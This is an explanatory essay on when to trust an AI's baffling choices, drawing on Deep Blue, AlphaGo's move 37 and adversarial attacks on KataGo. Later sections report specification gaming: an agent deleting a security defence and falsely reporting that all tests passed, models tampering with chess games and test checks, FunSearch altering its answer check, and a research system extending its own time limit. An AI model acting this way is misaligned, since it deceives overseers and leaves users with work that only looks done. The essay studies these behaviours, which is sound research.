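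The bug is fairly certain, because two of the machine's builders have confirmed it. How Kasparov interpreted the move is much less certain. Campbell says he heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind it. The statistician Nate Silver later argued that the move shook Kasparov's confidence. In Silver's account, as Andy Boyd of the University of Houston retells it, Kasparov concluded that such counterintuitive play must be "a sign of superior intelligence".

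Kasparov denies the story. His aide Mig Greengard told Foo, with Kasparov's permission, that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him. The computer chess programmer Robert Hyatt also thinks the psychological part is idle speculation, and remembers Kasparov as all smiles after game 1. There is no good way to settle this, because a proud champion may not want to admit he was rattled, and the anecdote appeals to people who write popular books.

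Hyatt's own posts are better evidence of how the presumption works. At first he didn't believe Deep Blue had made a random move. Another participant pointed out that Hyatt had earlier suggested the rook move might have been the best one Deep Blue could see, which would have meant it had searched incredibly deep. Hyatt accepted that the move came from a bug once he saw the quotations from Hsu's book. So an expert on chess programs, who wasn't playing in the match and had years to think about it, had suggested that a random move might be the result of deep calculation.

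In game 2 Kasparov offered a pawn as a trap. Computers of the time usually took such pawns, but Deep Blue declined it and played a strong quiet move. Kasparov could hardly believe a machine had played it, and he accused IBM's team of cheating. There were ordinary chess reasons for the move. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) reports that the top engines of 2015 all chose Deep Blue's 36th move too. Hyatt reproduces the machine's log for the next move. In it, the queen move Kasparov expected ranked first until a deeper search lowered its score from 55 to 32, and Deep Blue then switched to a bishop move that scored 37.

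Later in the same game, according to Greengard, Deep Blue made a real mistake that gave Kasparov a chance of a draw. Kasparov resigned without trying for it. Greengard says that against a human, Kasparov would have suspected a miscalculation and tried for the draw, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

That is the presumption of hidden reasons, and here it may have lost a world champion half a point, though Blay, in *Some questions after move 37*, a blog post from March 2016, notes that later computer analysis rates the final position as a win for Deep Blue anyway. Either way, Greengard's account of the reasoning still holds. He says it seemed impossible that something could "play like God, then play like an idiot" within one game. This is a decent assumption about a strong human player, since skill in one position usually goes with skill in the next. But Deep Blue could find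 a move that few grandmasters would trust a machine to find and also, because of a fault in how it managed its clock, play a move at random.

### AlphaGo's errors in game 4

AlphaGo also made baffling moves that were bad, though it had no known bug of this kind. In game 4, on 13 March 2016, Lee Sedol's move 78 wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the center. Hassabis wrote online during the game that AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% at that point and only collapsed around move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of poor moves and eventually resigned.

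Three days earlier, the experts had mistaken a good move for a bad one. Anyone who concluded from this that AlphaGo's baffling moves should be presumed good would have assumed that move 79 and the strange moves after it were also part of a plan, and would have been wrong about all of them. Blay's post, which appeared after AlphaGo's third win, had already offered an excuse for moves that looked like mistakes. It argues that because the program ignored the margin of victory, its apparent endgame mistakes could be a careful way of protecting a lead. Blay concludes that it's hard to know how good AlphaGo really is.

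The explanation is correct but incomplete. Such a program will also give away points when it wrongly calculates that it is ahead, as AlphaGo did for several moves in game 4. To an observer, these moves look much like the relaxed moves of a program that really is winning. Checking AlphaGo's confidence wouldn't have helped, because that confidence was mistaken too.

Blay also suggests that if AlphaGo was already winning, move 37 (P10) may have been one of several moves that would have won. Such a move is sound and can baffle everyone even if there is no deep reason for it.

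### Blind spots in stronger engines

Such lapses may persist even as engines improve. KataGo, a free Go engine released in 2019, plays far better than any human, and professionals use it to analyze their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for its weaknesses by training a second program solely to beat it.

This program, the adversary, could query KataGo's network during training but couldn't see inside it. It learned by playing frozen copies of KataGo, first weak ones, then stronger ones. With about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of its games against a version strong enough to beat the best humans. The adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on good home hardware.

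The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. A human player would notice the danger and save the stones. KataGo typically rates its chances above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect that it is losing until one move before the capture. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, studied the games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of their games online, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead big enough for a human professional to beat anyone.

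An amateur watching one of these games might see KataGo leave a big group in danger and find no good reason for it. She also knows that KataGo is much stronger than she is and that it calculates a near-certain win. Under the presumption, she should conclude that there is a good reason she has missed. In fact she is right that this is a mistake, and she could explain why to a child.

The 99% used in Bayes' rule rests on KataGo's record, which is an average over the situations that have come up. That record was excellent, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw in the three years people had been examining KataGo's play. But an opponent who looks for weaknesses chooses the situations, and in those KataGo won only about 3% of its games. A strange KataGo move in an ordinary game between friends is still very probably good, but Simpson's commander has less reason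 to rely on the average because the enemy adapts to whatever it meets.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defense and two others, and trained new adversaries against each:

- **Training on hand-made examples of the trap.** This stopped the original adversary completely. A new one with a larger ring won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when the network searched very deeply.
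- **Nine rounds of attack and defense.** In each round one program looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. The last attacker still won 42% of its games against the last defender at the same search depth.
- **A different type of neural network.** The researchers trained a professional-level Go program on the design behind today's language models, in case the older design was to blame. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted attack.

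All of the defenses made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found it easy to protect an engine against any one known attack. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with, but the engines had not learned whatever lets a person see them all as the same trick.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the capture, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and giving away the stones would not have helped it even without the rule. The adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023, which was searching at a moderate depth that was still enough for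 superhuman play. KataGo's move was a blunder, but a generous spectator could easily have taken it for a deep sacrifice, because Go players do sacrifice stones for good reasons.

More recent news of a human beating KataGo is different because the human had a handicap. In September 2026 PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had defeated KataGo on 21 July. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he won two of three games with a two-stone handicap, which gave him a large lead at the start of each. By engine estimates, he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning.

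Before the series, Shin said that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, and he lost the first game after his chances of winning had briefly passed 99%. Afterwards he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with a two-stone handicap. He won the last game by playing solidly for territory, so the series isn't evidence of a blind spot. If anything, it confirms that KataGo is so strong in normal play that the best player alive needs a head start to compete with it. A much weaker player who knows the trick with the ring could give KataGo a head start instead.

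### Why the good surprise became the famous one

People who cite move 37 have usually heard of it because it worked. If AlphaGo had played P10 and lost, the commentators' first reaction would have stood, and Go players might remember the move as a typical computer mistake. This selection effect makes baffling choices seem to succeed more often than they do, because people hear mostly about the ones that worked.

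The two invented systems show how strong the effect can be. Suppose people retell every baffling choice that turned out well, but only one in 25 of those that turned out badly. Then 99% of the stories about the Go engine and 90% of those about the business adviser are about successes. A listener would think both systems' strange choices nearly always work out, although about three-quarters of the adviser's are bad.

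Game 4 is well known, but people remember it for Lee's move 78 rather than AlphaGo's reply, so even AlphaGo's defeat is remembered as a story about a brilliant surprise. Stories like this also tend to get exaggerated as they are retold. Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a critical survey of contests between people and game programs, gives both as close to 1 in 10 million.

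The result of a game can also determine how people describe its moves. Canaan and colleagues cite "Be Afraid", a 1997 magazine article about Deep Blue. The article described the machine's play as mere calculation in game 1, which Deep Blue lost, and as brilliant, creative and even human in game 2, which it won. Deep Blue used the same hardware and the same kind of search in both games.

To avoid relying on famous cases, someone could list every move that baffled the experts before knowing the result, and then check how many were sound. Campbell's team did something like this informally for Deep Blue. For AlphaGo's match, we have only the famous cases.

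### Reasons that people find afterwards

Strange moves often stop being baffling once people have studied them, as move 37 did. This may not mean there was a good reason all along, because people are good at finding reasons for things they already believe to be right.

Go players noticed this soon after they began learning from engines. In *On AI vs human thinking*, a forum discussion, the Go writer John Fairbairn says he has nothing against AI but objects to "AI worship", which he compares to a cargo cult. Another participant, Kirby, says explanations of Go moves are often a bit subjective, for example, that Black is happy because he gets enough influence. Kirby argues that players who already know an engine chose a move are sure there must be a reason for it, so they can come up with one they would not otherwise accept.

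For example, Deep Blue's rook move was random, but Hyatt had a sensible explanation for it. He thought the machine had looked so far ahead that every other move seemed worse.

Bill Spight, who had started the argument by explaining an engine's move after the fact, replied that people usually explain their own intuitive decisions afterwards too. He also mentioned researchers who had studied an opaque algorithm's answers and found a simple three-parameter formula that gave nearly the same answers. Nobody had found the formula before the algorithm supplied them. So people can learn something real by working backwards from a machine's choice, and Spight expected Go players to get new concepts this way.

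His example differs from most Go commentary in that the researchers could compare their formula with the algorithm's other answers and measure how far off it was. A commentator who says that a stone "works well with the top" rarely commits to a prediction. To test such remarks, one could give strong players a mixture of an engine's best moves and its known blunders, tell them that every move was the engine's first choice, and ask for the reasons. If they explained the blunders as fluently as the good moves, then being able to find a reason for a move would not be evidence that the move is sound.

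The Deep Blue team worked more like Spight's researchers than like the commentators. They examined the machine's alternatives and found that those lost or made things worse, but their investigation could have counted against the move. One player in the forum thread had little patience with explanations of any kind. He listed things he had learned from AI, from surrounding and killing groups to counting, and said that he just plays the moves and sometimes wins nowadays.

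## Why the objective has to be fixed and known

A Go player who copies an engine's moves without understanding them still knows they are meant to win the game, because the engine's developers trained it to win, and he wants to win too. The invented business adviser was riskier to follow, partly because 50 of its 1,000 choices served some objective other than the company's. Those 50 may have been as skilful as the rest, so thinking more highly of the adviser's ability would not have helped anyone spot them.

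### Knowing the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, explains why it makes sense to trust a stronger player. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to guess either man's next move, or even to guess differently for each. But he can predict that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes Kasparov is good enough to achieve it.

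His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he gets into the car because he is confident enough that he will arrive in time. To be that confident, he has to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

A driver's skill includes planning a route and knowing the city, but not wanting the passenger to catch his flight. Suppose the passenger gets into the car of a stranger who drives superbly and knows every street. He can be just as sure that the car will arrive where the stranger wants to go, but he doesn't know where that is. If the stranger means to rob him, the stranger's skill leaves the passenger worse off.

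The argument for deferring to a decision nobody understands has the same two parts: the system is better than its overseers at the task (premise 4), and it aims at what they want (premise 5). Without premise 5, premise 4 implies only that the system will succeed at something, which may not be what its overseers want.

Yudkowsky also says in *Expected Creative Surprises* that when he plays a superior opponent, each surprising move the opponent makes leaves him "more confident" that he will lose. One reader replied that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable, but each remarkably dumb move makes it more certain that the random player will lose.

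Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, turns this contrast into a thought experiment. An observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and a second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities, so on any one turn the observer expects the same from both. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought very unlikely, it has probably found something better than he could see, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one drawn by chance. The observer's conclusion about the move depends entirely on what he believes about how each player chooses.

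This seems to contradict the result from Bayes' rule that a choice's strangeness counts against it. But Arbital's observer assumes that Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest and rates moves better than he does. An overseer who allows for faults can't assume that. Near the end of game 1 in 1997, a fault made Deep Blue choose one move at random, as RandomBlue would.

Arbital adds that people can sometimes recognize skill without knowing the goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine with superconducting cables that carried power very efficiently, they could conclude that its builders were highly intelligent, but that would be a poor reason to switch on a machine whose purpose they didn't know.

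### One purchase under two objectives

Liberty's company that buys chips before a shortage can show the problem in numbers, all of them invented here. An AI adviser recommends paying double today's price for ten years' supply of chips, and the directors can see no reason to do it. Suppose that a shortage really is coming and only the adviser has noticed. The company's options are then as follows:

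| Option | Profit over ten years | Chips secured |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips as needed | $20 billion | 5 million |
| Sign a two-year contract | $24 billion | 7 million |
| Pay double for ten years' supply | $31 billion | 10 million |

The directors want ten-year profit, which takes ten years to measure, so the developers may instead have trained the adviser on the number of chips secured. That number would be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Paying double ranks first in both columns, so an adviser that optimizes for profit and one that optimizes for chips would both recommend it, and the directors could not tell from the recommendation which adviser they had.

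If no shortage is coming, paying double wastes a lot of money. The profit-seeking adviser would not recommend it, but the chip-seeking one still would. Imagine 100 companies in this position, each with a 10% chance of a shortage and an adviser that forecasts shortages perfectly. Ninety of the advisers seek profit and ten seek chips.

Nine of the profit-seeking advisers foresee a shortage and recommend the purchase. All ten chip-seeking advisers recommend it, though only one of their companies faces a shortage. Of these 19 recommendations, 10 are good, or about 53%.

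If the directors knew that their adviser sought profit, the recommendation would prove that a shortage was coming, and they could safely buy without understanding why. Yudkowsky has the same kind of confidence in Kasparov. The chance of a shortage would stay at 10% if they knew that the adviser sought chips, because it would then recommend buying whether or not a shortage was coming. A 10% doubt about the objective lowers the chance of a shortage, given the recommendation, from 100% to about 50%, even though every adviser forecasts perfectly.

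A good outcome wouldn't show which kind of adviser a company has either. Of the ten companies whose purchase pays off, nine have a profit-seeking adviser, the same 90% as at the start. The tenth has a chip-seeking adviser that now has an impressive success on its record.

To tell the two apart, the directors need a decision where the two objectives would lead to different choices, such as whether to sell spare chips when the price peaks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this idea to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model plays a customer service agent and is told to end each conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. Some customers are friendly and satisfied, and others are belligerent.

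If the link is missing from one conversation, the model may have left it out by accident. The researchers measure how much more often it omits the link for belligerent customers than for friendly ones. Accidental omissions would be equally common in both groups, so a higher rate for belligerent customers suggests that the model is optimizing for high ratings by avoiding angry reviews.

### What Go supplies

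In a Go match, winning is a complete measure of success, and both sides accept it before they start. Nobody in Seoul could complain afterwards that AlphaGo had won the game but failed at something more important. Running a company or advising a government is an *open-ended setting*, a task with no agreed complete measure of success. Even profit was a simplification in the chip example.

DeepMind could also train AlphaGo directly on the result, which is not possible in every game with a clear winner. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. A computer can easily detect a win, but, as Dharna and colleagues explain, programs win so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore usually train them on the game's score, which counts things like monsters killed and gold collected.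 In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters over and over. AlphaGo didn't need a substitute like this, because when a program plays Go against itself, one side wins every game, however badly both play.

A Go move also can't break anything or hurt anyone, so a score that ignored everything outside the game was good enough for AlphaGo.

DeepMind lost this advantage when it trained a controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in place. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had spent years perfecting their own controllers and doubted that a neural network could do the job. Dharna and colleagues quote Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, who recalls the physicists' awe at the first successful results, when the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

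It had done so with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team took those coils away from the controller and retrained it successfully.

This is about as close to move 37 as a case outside games can get. A program broke a rule that every expert followed, and succeeded. But the experts had a good reason for their rule, which the score left out. The Go players' rule against shoulder hits on the fifth line was only advice about winning, so a program that won by breaking it had rebutted the only argument for it. In engineering, medicine or war, an odd-looking professional rule may protect something that nobody thought to include in the score.

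### Brilliance and exploits in one collection

The tokamak story comes from the same collection as Silver's and Lanctot's memories of move 37. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 anecdotes about the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, and the other ten come from public interviews, papers and posts. The editors asked for stories through their networks and on social media, and approached some researchers directly, including people who had told them a suitable story over drinks at a conference.

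The editors mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will, for example, blackmail someone, because such tests are meant to draw out bad behavior. The editors wanted surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else.

Many of the stories are about an *exploit*, a choice that scores well on the proxy without doing what people wanted. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. The collection's own chapters divide the stories like this:

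| Chapter | Stories | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman play | 4 | Strong strategies that surprised experts, including move 37 and an AI that abandoned its home territory in the board game Diplomacy, later attacked back into it and finished in a very strong position |
| Reward hacking | 12 | Exploits, including a robot claw that only seemed to grasp objects |
| Language models and similar systems | 6 | Five exploits, and one model that noticed it was being tested |
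| Science | 4 | Discoveries and new methods |

In total, there are 17 exploits, four cases of brilliant play and four cases from science. Three of the science cases also had problems. The tokamak controller strained its reactor, an automated research system edited its own code to extend its time limit, and FunSearch, a program that made a mathematical discovery, tampered with its answer check. The fourth, the discovery of an unexpected quantum optics experiment, had no such problem.

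The collection establishes the counterpart of the possibility claim: a capable system's baffling choice can score very well and still be worthless. It doesn't show that exploits are four times as common as brilliant moves. The call for stories was for surprises, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", so failures were more likely to be included, just as successes like move 37 are more likely to become famous. Nobody counted all the training runs in which nothing odd happened, either.

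The best-known example is from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but players also get points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect success in the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove its boat in circles, knocking them over each time they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, but the program scored about 20% more on average than human players.

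Someone who had seen only the scores would have had a decent case for trusting this program. It outscored people, and its strange driving did have a hidden reason, which was that it earned a lot of points. An observer who presumed there was a hidden reason would have been correct, but that reason did not justify letting the boat carry on.

For a while, the researchers mistook the NetHack exploit for real success. Their program had to reach the Oracle, a character found between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. They rewarded it for doing what a language model rated as progress, and its measured success rate was 40%, whereas earlier methods had often failed.

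Then they looked at how it played. The program stayed on the first level and hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating it makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing appearance, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether the Oracle's image was next to the player.

Earlier programs had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better, in which case its greater ability made the exploit possible. Yudkowsky's passenger has the same problem with a driver who knows more streets, because the extra streets also lead to places other than the airport.

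Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write short programs, which an automatic evaluator ran and scored. The model then tried to improve on the better ones. One task was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch's programs led to the biggest improvement in 20 years in the size known to be achievable.

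Some of the code also contained a symmetry that the researchers hadn't expected. They used it to narrow the search and found much larger sets of a related kind. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, said of the solutions, "When I study them, I learn something."

Alex Novikov, another member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues about the programs that cheated. Some returned complex numbers when the scoring code expected ordinary ones. FunSearch also found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match. The same search, guided by the same kind of score, had also found new mathematics. Both the discoveries and the cheats scored highly, and somebody had to read the code to tell them apart.

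In these cases the researchers eventually understood what had gone wrong. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer doubts that people could do the same with an AI far more intelligent than themselves. He imagines that ants, wanting protection, have somehow given humans a deep sense of satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. The humans then breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ant colonies to spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

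The choice in this thought experiment would baffle the ants however long they studied it, and the hidden reason for it is bad for them. The thought experiment does not show how likely such an outcome is.

### Beating a chess engine by other means

Winning is as clearly defined in chess as in Go, but a clear objective doesn't always prevent cheating. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, told language models to beat a strong chess engine. Some of them interfered with the game instead of trying to outplay their opponent. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did this in 88% of runs. Two chat models without this training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't interfere unless the researchers nudged them.

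Deep Blue and o3 had the same stated objective, to win at chess. But Deep Blue could only make chess moves, while o3 could also act on the computer running the game. A system that can do that can "win" in ways no chess player would call winning. AlphaGo could only place stones, so people watching Move 37 never had to wonder whether the program was playing Go.

### Exploits in newer models

Most newer measurements concern programming. *Truthgate* (2026) points out a weakness in common tests of coding agents, which are language models that write and run code on their own. The tests run on the files the agent leaves behind, which the agent controls.

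A benchmark called ImpossibleBench makes such exploits easy to count. It consists of existing programming tasks altered so that nobody can pass them legitimately, which means every pass is an exploit. According to *Truthgate*, the most capable models available often pass by changing the tests, writing special code for the cases being tested, or redefining what "equal" means so that a wrong answer counts as right.

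*Every Model Cheats* and *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey of problems with AI evaluation, collect rates from several other tests. The figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, are from 2025. The Reward Hacking Benchmark appeared in 2026.

| Test | Models | Rate of exploits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, general tasks | Frontier models of the time | 0.7% of runs |
| METR, research engineering tasks | Frontier models of the time | Over 30% of runs |
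| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Newest Claude models tested | 0% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against combining figures like these into one rate, because the tests differ in what they count as an exploit and in how easily a model can reach the scoring code. Even so, METR's two figures differ by a factor of more than 40, so a model's good record on one kind of task may be weak evidence of how it will behave on another. Closing loopholes also helps, and in the Reward Hacking Benchmark, a better-protected test environment cut exploits by about 88%.

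These rates matter because exploits are likely to be overrepresented among the choices that baffle people. Suppose, as in the earlier invented examples, that experts find 2% of sound choices and 50% of exploits baffling, and that the system makes no other mistakes. Exploits would then make up about 15% of the baffling choices if they were 0.7% of all its choices, and about 91% if they were 30%.

Low cheating rates also call for some caution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current detection methods underdeveloped and notes that many rely on another language model to read the agent's reasoning afterwards and judge whether it cheated. The Reward Hacking Benchmark gave models no internet access, so its 0% rate doesn't cover a model that looks up answers online.

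### Whether language models know what people mean

A good objection to the boat and dungeon examples is that exploits may be mostly a problem of older systems, which had no information about what people meant. The only information the CoastRunners program had about races was its score. A language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including a great deal about races and cheating. If asked whether the designers wanted the boat to circle in a lagoon, it would answer no.

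Some of the evidence supports this. The newest Claude models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark had no recorded exploits, and the chat models in the chess study did not tamper with the game. Dharna and colleagues also describe a comparison from Minecraft, a building game. OpenAI trained a program to imitate people in online videos of the game, then rewarded it for obtaining items. A glitch let it add a useless item to its inventory without crafting it, and the reward system counted the item.

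The program trained on a broad range of videos exploited the glitch and never learned to make even a pickaxe. A version trained only on the first few minutes of play, when people constantly craft simple tools, did not exploit it. The researchers think this version had a stronger tendency to craft things properly. Human examples prevented the exploit only when enough of them covered the relevant situation.

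Other evidence shows that understanding people's aims is not enough. METR found that models which exploited its tasks showed awareness that users didn't want this. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a coding agent that was explicitly instructed to preserve a defense against session fixation, a way of hijacking someone's login. The researchers had corrupted one of the tests so that it conflicted with the instructions. The agent could have reported the conflict, but it removed the defense and reported that all tests had passed.

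The reply confuses what a system can say about people's aims with what its own choices aim at. Human writing can teach a model a lot about people's aims, but its later training may reward something else. For example, DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a variant of V3 trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Its exploit rate was about 23 times V3's, though it is unlikely to have understood people that much less. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as only suggestive because it involves one family of models and one test.

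Dharna and colleagues go further and argue that language models "supercharge" the old failures, because the models' grasp of human norms gives them more to exploit. The anecdotes support this only weakly. The programs that played NetHack and Minecraft weren't language models, and the other anecdotes show that language models produce exploits, but not that they produce more than older systems did. The 0% result is evidence against the claim, at least for the tasks in that benchmark.

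Developers can apparently train a model not to exploit the tests they know how to build. This is easier in programming, where a researcher can make a task impossible and count any pass as an exploit. A company can't easily do the same for an AI adviser that recommends paying double for chips, because it would first need to know which purchases were exploits.

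## How quickly and how surely a choice can be checked

A company that can't tell beforehand whether its AI adviser's strange purchase is an exploit may not be able to tell from the results either. In Game 2 in Seoul, AlphaGo's move 37 looked wrong, and AlphaGo won a few hours later. But one win couldn't show whether AlphaGo was a stronger player than Lee Sedol, which takes many games to find out, or whether move 37 was good, which requires comparing it with the other moves AlphaGo could have played.

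### How many results it takes to show skill

AlphaGo's 4–1 score is weaker evidence of its strength than it must have seemed at the time. If two players are exactly equal, each has about a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five. Researchers usually want a result that luck would produce no more than 5% of the time, counting lopsided scores in either direction. Even 5–0 would not meet that standard, because one of two equal players would win all five games about 6% of the time.

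AlphaGo's longer record is much more convincing. An online archive of its games, titled *AlphaGo*, lists 60 wins and no losses for an improved version that played fast games on two Go servers around New Year 2017. That streak implies a true winning rate above about 95% against those opponents. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from self-play, had beaten the Seoul version 100–0. The Seoul version, which played move 37, was therefore far from perfect and could still make many bad moves.

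Smaller differences in skill take many more trials to detect. Suppose a system succeeds in 55% of its decisions and the directors want to distinguish this from a coin toss. The number of independent trials they need is roughly:

*n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²*

Here p₀ is 0.50, the success rate of a coin toss, and p₁ is 0.55, the system's success rate. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the directors an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real. They would need about 780 trials. For a system that succeeds 60% of the time they would need about 190, and for one that succeeds 51% of the time nearly 20,000.

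AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, or about 19 per second, so it played 780 games in less than a minute. A company that made two comparable acquisitions a year would need 390 years to make 780.

An AI's advice on acquisitions is harder to test than its Go moves. Two equal Go programs each win half their games, so the baseline is known to be 50%, but nobody knows how often a company's own managers would have made good acquisitions. To distinguish an adviser that succeeds 55% of the time from managers who succeed 50% of the time, the company would need about 1,565 acquisitions by each. The acquisitions also wouldn't be independent, since one recession can ruin several of them at once.

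### Grading a single move

AlphaGo placed 106 of the 211 stones in game 2. A player can make one bad move in 106 and still win, particularly if the opponent makes worse ones, so the win is only slight evidence that any particular move was good.

The same problem arises when Go programs learn from self-play. Facebook AI Research (2019) trained its engine, ELF OpenGo, on 20 million games and says the engine never had information about which moves in a game had mattered most.

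There is a more direct way to judge a move once a much stronger player is available. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, use an engine to choose its own move in the same position, then compare its estimates of the winning chances after each move:

*gap = V(position after the engine's move) − V(position after the move actually played)*

Shin and his coauthors used an engine's estimates of the player's chance of winning to evaluate 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. They found that the median move lost 1.7 percentage points. A researcher would need to play about 14,000 games to the end from each of the two positions being compared to confirm a loss that small.

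Move 37 does well on this kind of test. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's main developer says that one of its recent networks gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search, compared with AlphaGo's 1 in 10,000. The figures differ mainly because AlphaGo's network was predicting human players, while KataGo's learned from self-play. The developer thinks the move needed good judgment about the whole board rather than deep calculation.

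The developer also says that the engine's estimate barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options about as good. A small change is normal for a good move, because the estimate before the move is already based on the player continuing well, and large changes come from mistakes. Move 37 can therefore be entirely sound without having won the game.

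AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is usually credited with winning game 2, but that is disputed. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver recalling that the move made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that "ended up winning the game". *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post written the day after the game, says that in analytical terms the move "did not win the game". It cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards, before he ran short of time and seemed to stumble.

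According to the post, the blow was more psychological. Its writer had estimated that Kasparov played 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue, and thought something similar might have happened to Lee. If so, move 37 helped AlphaGo partly by baffling Lee, and that would be a poor reason to admire a baffling plan from one's own adviser.

The post also asks who besides AlphaGo could check the commentators' opinions, since chess engines had already found many errors in classic commentaries.

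KataGo's evaluation of move 37 is better evidence than AlphaGo's because KataGo had no part in the game. But the two programs learned in much the same way, so they may share some mistakes. KataGo also has blind spots, such as the ring of stones, but there was no such trap on the board at the time. The position was quiet and depended on long-term judgment, where modern engines are strongest, so their favorable evaluation of the move is good evidence.

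Detailed analysis of the moves took much longer to get than the result of the game. DeepMind published its detailed commentaries in September 2016, six months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, and AI Sensei's analysis came out in December 2019. The wait was even longer for the "ear-reddening" move, one of the most famous in Go history, which the 17-year-old Honinbo Shusaku played in 1846 to the surprise of a much more established player. When Facebook AI Research had ELF OpenGo examine it, the engine rated a different move as better with high confidence. People had admired Shusaku's move for a century and a half without establishing that it was the best one, though the engine's result doesn't show that it was bad.

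Being able to examine the alternatives also seems to help people learn. Shin and colleagues found that professional Go players' moves improved after open-source engines appeared in October 2017. With those engines, players could try any move and see the engine's reply and the effect on their winning chances. AlphaGo had shown only the moves it played, and the results suggest that watching those moves had not helped professionals much.

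### Where else a verdict is available

Outside Go, people may wait much longer for a verdict, have no way to see the alternative, or disagree about who should judge.

| Choice | Time to a verdict | Access to the alternative | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go game | Hours | Engines can replay it from any position | The rules |
| Computer-checked proof | Minutes to days once written | Not needed to establish that the proof is valid | A proof checker, and people who read the theorem |
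| Quantum optics design | A quick calculation, then a laboratory test | Physicists can calculate and build other designs | Theory and measurement |
| Chip layout | Hours or days in design software, longer in a finished chip | Good, for those who have the design data | Engineers, who may disagree about the comparison |
| New drug | Years | A control group, which shows the average effect | Regulators and independent researchers |
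| Corporate or state strategy | Years or decades | None | Directors, investors, voters and historians |

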